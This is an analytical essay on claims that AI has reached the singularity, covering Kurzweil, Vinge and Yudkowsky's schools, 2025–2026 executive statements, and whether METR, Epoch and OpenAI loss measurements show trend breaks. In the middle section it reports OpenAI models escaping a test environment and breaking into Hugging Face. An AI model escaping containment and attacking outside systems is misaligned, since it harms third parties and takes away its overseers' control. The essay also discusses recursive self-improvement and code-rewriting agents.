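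The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than the reasoning behind it. Language models got most of the way to human-level AI by learning from text, using huge amounts of computing and hardly any knowledge of the brain. This partly answers Linden, because more computing did bring more ability once engineers had a suitable learning method. But the models' uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

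Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor does set a precise test. By the end of 2029, a machine must hold two-hour typed conversations with three judges and convince at least two of them that it is human. But imitating a person for two hours is a different skill from doing a person's job, so Kurzweil could win the bet even if his broader forecast failed.

Vinge's forecast period ends in 2030, about a year later. His forecast is harder to meet because it requires an intelligence greater than ours. The merger forecast for 2045 is too far away to judge, though brain implants are still mostly experimental and used in small numbers of patients.

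### Three schools that contradict each other

Yudkowsky (2007) divided these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when key inventions will arrive. |
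| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds greater than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict what will happen. |
| Intelligence Explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence. |

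The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Kurzweil predicts 16 years of smooth progress between human-level AI and the singularity. He also describes life afterwards in some detail, including microscopic robots that let people eat whatever they like and stay thin. If Vinge's strong claim is true, nobody can know any of that. If the strong claim about an intelligence explosion is true, the progress could take far less than 16 years, because machines thinking at electronic speeds would be doing the research.

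Vinge and Kurzweil disagree much less about the years before machines overtake people. Vinge reached his estimate of 2005 to 2030 largely by extending the trend in computer hardware, much as Kurzweil did, but he denies that anyone can keep extending it once machines overtake people.

The strong version of Vinge's claim also goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But you could have predicted that it would beat an amateur without foreseeing any of its moves. People may likewise be able to predict some outcomes of a superintelligence's work, such as whether it will achieve its goals, without knowing how it will produce them. Kurzweil's prediction of diet robots specifies the method, so Vinge's objection fully applies to it.

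Yudkowsky also complained about a popular use of "the singularity" to mean only that something huge and unspecified is about to happen. Some announcements since 2025 are uncomfortably close to this use.

### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* borrowed from all three schools. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is the usual word for the start of an intelligence explosion. Altman also called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But he described progress as "one smooth curve", as Kurzweil would, and made forecasts for particular years.

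The first of these forecasts, that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out new insights, was correct. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. The second forecast was that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Good forecasts are evidence that Altman understands the technology, but they count slightly against his metaphor, because people who have passed Vinge's event horizon should not be able to make them.

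The essay got a mixed reception. Kahn (2025) reports in *Past the event horizon?* that some readers accused Altman of shameless hype. The blogger Zvi worried about the opposite in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that the essay tried to reassure people when the default outcome is "for everything to be not fine".

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended the company's presentation at a developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reports that Hassabis takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds that he chose provocative language to make governments and economists prepare, and that he still did not expect AGI until about 2030. The following month, he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of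 Business, 2026).

Altman was blunter in July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk, who had been saying the same since January, agreed, "We are in the Singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". That phrase is less dramatic and at least suggests something measurable.

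By December, Altman was again describing the singularity as a future event. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity". People can't be past an event horizon in June 2025, in the singularity in July 2026 and on its eve in December unless the meaning of "singularity" changes. His latest use seems closest to Vinge's. He wants governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wants AI companies to agree on common limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

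Others gave reasons that outsiders can check. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, although they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn reports that Stripe's new sign-ups rose 50% in a year and that the number of firms incorporated through a Stripe service more than doubled. Cheap and useful software could explain this growth just as well as a singularity could.

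Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case in a speech to an International Monetary Fund meeting in October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI drastically speeding up science and technology until humans struggle to keep up. He notes that research productivity in most countries has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. As evidence of a change, he cites AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, drugs that AI largely designed, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

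Clark's examples show that AI can now contribute to frontier research. They don't yet show that science as a whole has sped up, which he mostly presents as something to expect in the coming years. He also says that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, but ten times as much code need not mean ten times as many discoveries. Clark quotes Vinge in support, but Vinge required greater-than-human intelligence for a singularity, and faster science without it would be what he called a glut of technical riches.

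*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher but doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson imagines sending the news of September 2026 back twenty years and asks whether his younger self would have called it the beginning of a singularity. He answers yes, and thinks it would be cheating to raise the standard now.

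### The rebuttals

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, checks current AI against the definitions one by one. He argues that AI has not brought an age of abundance, that people can still switch it off, and that nobody has merged with a computer. He also counted how many of ten expert-level tasks, which he had once listed for a bet, current AI could do, and found no more than two. He made that count before OpenAI's October papers, so it may be out of date. He complained that the chief executives had not defined the word, which was fair to Altman and Musk but less fair to Hassabis, who had offered a nearly useless definition in May.

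Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that the singularity has a precise meaning, which requires a machine to exceed human intelligence and improve itself repeatedly. They say that present models do neither. A model's learned parameters are fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. They also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on the same scale, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is greater.

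The point about fixed parameters is weaker than they suggest, because an intelligence explosion requires only that each machine help build a better successor, which it can do without altering itself. Kahn (2025) describes an intermediate case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program code. After 80 rounds, its score on a programming benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%. The strategies it found still worked when researchers swapped in a different underlying model, so the gains came at least partly from the software around the model.

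Riemer and Peter have better support for their claim that people still run the loop. Axios reported in August that humans choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that using today's models is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

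Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, added another condition. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. By contrast, he said, the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task humans had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. None of Yudkowsky's three schools requires AI to be this independent. Even perfectly obedient machines could set off an intelligence explosion if their owners told them to.

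### What would count as a singularity?

Much of this argument would end if each speaker named an observation that would settle it. The table lists the main definitions and the closest thing to a test for each.

| Definition | What would show it | Observed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Human affairs cannot continue as people know them (reported by Ulam) | Work, family life and government stop functioning in familiar ways | No |
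| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | A machine, a network or an enhanced person outthinks the best humans in general | Only in some fields, such as mathematics |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Each generation of AI builds a better one sooner, with little human help | Only in part; AI speeds up the work, but people still direct it |
| Human-level AI by 2029, leading to the singularity (Kurzweil) | A machine does whatever a typical person can do | Not yet, with three years left |
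| Merger of people and machines in 2045 (Kurzweil) | Ordinary people greatly extend their minds with implants | No |
| AI drastically speeds up science (Clark) | Discoveries come much faster across many fields | In mathematics, but not clearly in science as a whole |
| News that would have looked like a singularity twenty years ago (Aaronson) | People from 2006 agree that it does | Aaronson says yes |
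| A gradual change in which wonders become routine (Altman) | He names no threshold | Impossible to say |
| The present era (Hassabis) | Nothing more is necessary | Yes, by definition |

The claim "we are in the singularity" can therefore be right by Aaronson's definition and wrong by Vinge's, even when people agree about what AI can do. If Clark and Marcus watched the same model prove a theorem, Clark would see science speeding up, while Marcus would see a machine that still could not do most of an expert's job.

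A definition is too loose to test when no possible observation would count against it. Hassabis's is an example, because people always live in the present era. Altman's essay has a subtler version of the problem. Both amazement and boredom at new AI abilities would fit a singularity, because the essay predicts that wonders will "become routine, and then table stakes". The black hole metaphor makes a singularity even harder to rule out. As Bostrom explains in The Week, a person falling into a black hole can cross the event horizon without noticing anything, so the absence of any visible change is no evidence that humanity hasn't crossed one.

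Aaronson's test is better because the answer could have been no, but the answer depends on which news he sends back. A list of newly proved theorems would astonish a reader in 2006, but a film of an ordinary family kitchen in 2026 would look familiar. Kurzweil's charts have the same weakness, because their results depended largely on the choice of events.

Clark could easily tighten his definition. US regulators approve roughly 50 new drugs a year, so he could predict, for example, that they will approve at least 100 a year by 2035. Drug approvals would be a crude measure of scientific progress, and clinical trials would delay them, but it would be clear whether the prediction had failed.

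### Singularities without an everything machine

None of these definitions requires one system that does every task. Vinge's comes closest to the God machine because it requires an intelligence beyond ours, but he allowed that intelligence to be a network or an enhanced human. He regarded a mind that was just faster than ours as only weakly superhuman.

An intelligence explosion has to end in superintelligence, but it could begin with systems that are good only at AI research, and several competing companies could each have one. Kurzweil also expected superhuman intelligence, but he thought it would be spread among billions of people who had merged with their machines, which is almost the opposite of a single machine with power over everyone.

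Von Neumann's remark, Clark's definition and the general idea of accelerating change require neither a single system nor superintelligence. Many specialised programs could speed up science if each handled one part of the work. However, Clark's evidence is linked to the everything machine, because he stresses that most of his examples rely on the same underlying model.

An everything machine could also exist without a singularity in Vinge's sense. A machine that did every human task as well as an average person would satisfy Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, but it would not be more intelligent than its makers. And if biologists found a way to raise human intelligence far enough, Vinge's singularity could happen without AI.

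## What an inflection point is, and whether AI progress shows one

People who expect the singularity often call its beginning an "inflection point". In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. In everyday use, it is any moment when progress turns sharply upward. The two meanings can be opposites, because a mathematical inflection point can be where growth starts to slow. A trend break, which is a lasting change in the growth rate of a measurable quantity, is more useful for judging whether AI progress has sped up sharply.

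### Four kinds of curve

Theodore Modis expected growth to follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. For example, a rumour in a village of 100 people spreads when someone who knows it meets someone who doesn't, so its speed depends on the size of both groups. If it spreads at N(100 − N)/100 people a day when N people know it, it reaches 9 new people a day when 10 know it, 25 when 50 know it, and 9 again when 90 know it. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. Taken literally, the claim that AI has reached an inflection point on such a curve means that its progress is about to slow.

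Hardly anyone who says AI has reached an inflection point means it in the mathematical sense. In January 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that two models released in late 2025 "represent an inflection point". He said models had improved only incrementally but had crossed an invisible line, after which they could solve many harder coding problems. That can happen while progress stays steady, because a small gain in reliability can turn a nearly useless program into a useful one. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A program that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time.

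An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. It always bends upward, so it has no inflection point. People often say that it has a "knee", where it stops looking flat and shoots up, but the position of the knee depends on the chart. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart that ends in year 10, it looks flat until it reaches about a tenth of the chart's height, late in year 6. On a chart that ends in year 20, it looks flat until late in year 16, and the bend from the first chart is too close to the bottom edge to see. Any exponential therefore seems to take off shortly before its chart ends, and since most charts end at the present day, the takeoff usually seems recent.

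A hyperbola such as 1/(T − t), the formula from the example of two rival developers, is steeper still, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is eight years away, the quantity doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. It would have to double infinitely many times within the eight years. No real quantity can do that, so even a hyperbola that fits the past perfectly must stop fitting before T.

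A trend break is a change in the growth rate. If something doubles every seven months, it grows 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold, in a year. If its doubling time falls to four months, it grows 2^(12/4), or 8-fold, in a year. On a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a trend break appears as a corner where the slope changes.

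Trend breaks are easy to confuse with one-off jumps. Suppose a score has risen by two points a month, from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. If it jumps once and then continues at the old pace, the next three scores might be 12, 14 and 16. If its pace doubles for good, they would be 10, 14 and 18. With a measurement error of two points either way, the two cases would be indistinguishable. Three months later, the score would be 22 after a one-off jump and 30 after a doubling of pace, and the difference would be obvious. Most arguments about whether AI is accelerating happen before such later measurements exist.

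### Doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. At t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero, so the population becomes infinite. The date, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, was partly a joke, and its statistical margin of error was about five and a half years. But the fit was serious, and it held up quite well for three decades after publication.

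| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

Under this formula, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, so a population twice as large grows at about twice the rate. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this happened because people cooperate, and larger populations are better at overcoming natural limits. The economist Michael Kremer later gave a fuller explanation, in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas. As long as extra food led to extra children, this loop could accelerate growth for thousands of years.

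The loop broke at its last step because people had fewer children, not more, when they became richer, healthier and better educated and could get contraception. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has a little over two now. World population growth peaked at more than 2% a year a few years after the paper came out, and has since fallen below 1%. On the paper's predicted doomsday date, which fell last month, there were about 8.3 billion people.

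The formula failed even though it described a real feedback loop and two thousand years of data supported it. Those data came entirely from a world in which prosperity led to larger families, so they contained no information about what would happen when that changed. Any forecast that extends a feedback loop in AI development could fail in the same way, even if the loop is clearly working today.

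### Growth modes and the world economy

Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, argued from the long history of growth that sharp turns are normal. In a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he described the world economy as a series of steady exponential growth modes. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people hunted and gathered, and about every 909 years after they began farming. The industrial mode has a doubling time of about 6.3 years, although the world economy has never quite reached that pace and now takes around twenty years to double.

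Each new mode was therefore between 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If another change of the same size followed the industrial mode, the economy would double every week or two. This prediction depends on only two transitions, a very small sample. It also doesn't specify what the next technology will be or when it will come.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted one accelerating curve to estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BC, in place of Hanson's separate modes. His model resembles von Foerster's hyperbola but includes random shocks, so it gives a range of futures instead of a single date. In the median future, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast, and argued that steady growth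 of a few per cent a year shouldn't be taken for granted. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model would have predicted.

Hanson and Roodman disagree about the shape of the curve, and ancient data are too poor to settle it, because both a smooth curve and a curve with a series of sharp bends can fit them. Published estimates of the world's population range from about 170 million to 400 million for the year 1, and from about 254 million to 345 million for the year 1000. At the extremes, the population could have doubled over that period or shrunk by more than a third. Estimates of output are worse, because for most of that period they are little more than the population multiplied by a guess about how poor people were.

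Growth has sped up enormously at least once, during the industrial revolution, for which the data are much better. A future trend break would therefore have a precedent, but finding out whether one has begun in AI requires measurements of AI.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave models the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and found where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon isn't the time the model takes, since a model may finish a four-hour human task in minutes.

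The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. That 1,500-fold increase is about ten and a half doublings in six years, which agrees with METR's headline estimate of one doubling every seven months. METR added that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six models supported this. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update, reports that the horizons of more recent models have doubled about every three and a half months, which is about tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. If the change lasts, it is a clear trend break.

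The measure has started to run out of tasks that are hard enough for new models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones, but by early 2026 the models had nearly mastered those as well. Suppose that the longest tasks take eight hours and a new model completes 80% of them, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. METR must then guess the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%, which is its horizon. If the odds halve each time a task gets twice as long, the horizon is 32 hours. If they fall by only a third each time, it is about 86 hours. The data can't show which estimate is right, and the two differ by nearly one and a half doublings.

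METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR now uses its own capability index alongside the time horizons. The newest horizons matter most for detecting an acceleration, but they are the least reliable.

A second problem is that code can pass an automatic test without being acceptable work. METR's *Notes* report its March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code from recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. *Are LLMs not getting better?* notes that this stricter standard cuts a 50-minute horizon to eight minutes, and argues that the acceptance rate rose in a single step in late 2024 and showed no clear improvement afterwards. A flat acceptance rate would matter a great deal for whether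 there is a trend break, whereas a lower horizon alone would not, because the doubling time stays the same if every horizon is six times too long. But the data came out in March, so they can't cover the much stronger models released since.

### Epoch's index of general ability

Epoch AI's capability index jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

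Epoch AI's newest analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, covers models that set a record when they were released. Scores rose by six points a year across ten ordinary language models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Scores rose by 14 points a year, about 2.3 times as fast, across thirteen reasoning models released from September 2024 to June 2026. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The two periods overlap by several months, so the comparison is between two kinds of model, not two periods.

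In an earlier report, Epoch AI tested the break more formally by comparing how well a straight line and a line that bends fitted the data. The bending line fitted better for three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had done little to train models for. If so, the break partly reflects which kinds of work developers chose to train models for.

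It is not yet clear whether there has been a second break since. Epoch's line, extended to mid-November 2026, gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range from about 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is at the top of that range. A score that high is unlikely if the old trend has continued, but one model can't establish a new trend.

Shorter periods are even less informative. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observed that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5 and was clearly better, but concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had accelerated. He was right to wait, because Epoch's index rose at a rate of 25 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but at only about five points a year from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, over an almost equally long period.

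*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a unit of AI ability that always means the same amount, as a degree of temperature does. The step from 130 to 140 might be larger or smaller than the step from 150 to 160, so progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. The paper also warns that benchmarks partly follow the models, because researchers write new tests for what the latest systems can almost do. Two measures could then show the same acceleration because they share this flaw.

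Lewis's first point weakens the case for a gradual acceleration more than the case for a sharp break. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a corner. If the rate at which a score rises jumps 2.3-fold on one day, it will also jump 2.3-fold that day on any smoothly stretched version of the scale. With a few noisy points a year, however, a sharp corner and a gentle bend are hard to tell apart.

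### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further, especially through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good results. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage, and a lower loss is better. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50% after the first three words, the loss on that token is about 0.69, and if it gave 25%, the loss is about 1.39.

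On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), so that developers could use it as a shared measure of progress. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own private code, which it had kept out of training, so the models couldn't have memorised it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This means the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

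In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio lies between about four and ten, depending on how METR fits the lines.

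The speed-up is surprising because loss usually gets harder to reduce as it falls. Some loss can never be removed, since nobody can predict every choice a programmer makes. If the removable part is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of what remains, the first increase cuts loss by 0.1, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.064. A developer that multiplied its computing power by ten every year would see loss fall more and more slowly.

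The sharpest objection is that the steep section of the loss record could be OpenAI catching up, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the break in the loss record occurs at almost the same time. OpenAI could have fixed its old problems, applied two years of ordinary research in one go and used computing power it had already built up. If so, the steep section should flatten when the backlog is gone. The record is consistent with this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years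 later.

Mowshowitz also points out that in 2024 OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. For example, one model might treat "chocolate" as a single token and give it a probability of 25%, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%. Both assign the whole word a probability of 25%, but the average loss per token is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. If the newer tokens are longer, the change would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later break look sharper than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that the private sample is small.

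Even if the break is real, it may not be a break in ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scores 149 with about the same loss. So loss stayed flat during some of the fastest improvement in what models could do.

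According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a trend break in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working out an answer. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly through using those tokens better before 2026, and more through pretraining afterwards. If they are right, the faster fall in loss reflects a change in the source of OpenAI's progress more than a change in its overall speed.

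In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in a model's loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose over time about 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress did not come from better pretraining. This may not hold for closed models.

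Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different private code, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

A small METR team also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined internal results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this comparison period and a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup.

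The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on it. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

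Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion may still be right, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment where the evidence was ambiguous.

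Two forum writers have interpreted the public part differently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suspects that much of the change was a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. The data also fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version still includes a smaller acceleration.

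The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looks at each company separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, because of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, also about twofold. The best models overall have not sped up twice, to four times the original pace. Perhaps, then, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, and AI assistance had little to do with it. This is a strong alternative explanation, and METR leaves some room for it, since it thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. A speedup from adopting a known technique should happen only once, whereas help from AI should keep increasing as the AI improves.

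Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore a well-informed company's forecast rather than a measurement of a trend break.

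### Four breaks at four dates

The measurements contain several apparent breaks, but they don't coincide.

| Measure | Approximate date of break | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Early 2024 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
| Epoch's index, best models | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | October 2025 | About 15 points a year | About 29 points a year |
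| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year |

The breaks in these measures look like separate events. If AI had passed a single turning point, most of the measures should have changed pace at about the same time. Several of the breaks have ordinary explanations, such as a new training method or a company that solved an old problem. The first two are probably linked, since both seem to reflect the arrival of reasoning models and the heavier reinforcement learning behind them.

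A series of separate improvements can still add up to fast growth, as successive technologies did in computing. The doubled pace also matters, because at 14 points a year Epoch's index rises as far in three years as it would have in seven at the old pace. But a single doubling isn't hyperbolic growth, which would require the pace to keep doubling at shorter and shorter intervals. After the best-documented break, in 2024, progress continued steadily at the new rate for almost two years.

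### Mathematics in 2026

One field did change abruptly. In November 2024, when Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier. In October OpenAI published its 722 papers on open problems. In November came a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann had studied a function that begins as the sum

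ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and conjectured that, apart from some easy cases, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single straight line. The positions of those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for 167 years. In early December, Techkoll reports, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. This was a claim that any four-dimensional shape that can be deformed into a sphere can also be deformed into one smoothly.

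By any ordinary standard, this is a sharp turn. Two years earlier no one could have used a model to settle a famous conjecture, and now the solutions come within weeks of each other. It is less clear that the models' underlying ability turned as sharply, because completely steady improvement can make test scores jump just as suddenly. Percentage scores follow a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. If the natural logarithm of a model's odds of solving a problem rises by 4 a year, a score that starts at 1.8% reaches 50% after one year and 98.2% after two. Scores on FrontierMath rose in roughly this way, although the benchmark's hardest tier was added later.

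The large number of solved problems has a similar explanation. Over centuries, mathematicians had built up a stock of open questions, nearly all of them at least slightly beyond their reach. Once models passed the level of the best mathematicians, they could work through much of that stock at once, so the number of solutions in 2026 partly reflects the size of the backlog. A better sign of lasting acceleration would be a rate that stays high after the most accessible problems are gone, or AI that poses important new questions as quickly as it answers old ones.

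Mathematics shows that steady progress can produce a sudden change in what AI can achieve, and that the change can go well beyond the human level. Whether the same happens in other fields depends on how much they resemble mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, a computer can check it step by step, and a model can attempt the same problem ten thousand times at little cost. Developers can also use such checks to reward correct answers during training. Programming and computer security share many of these features, and models have improved very quickly there too. METR's finding about Anthropic likewise concerns well-specified tasks.

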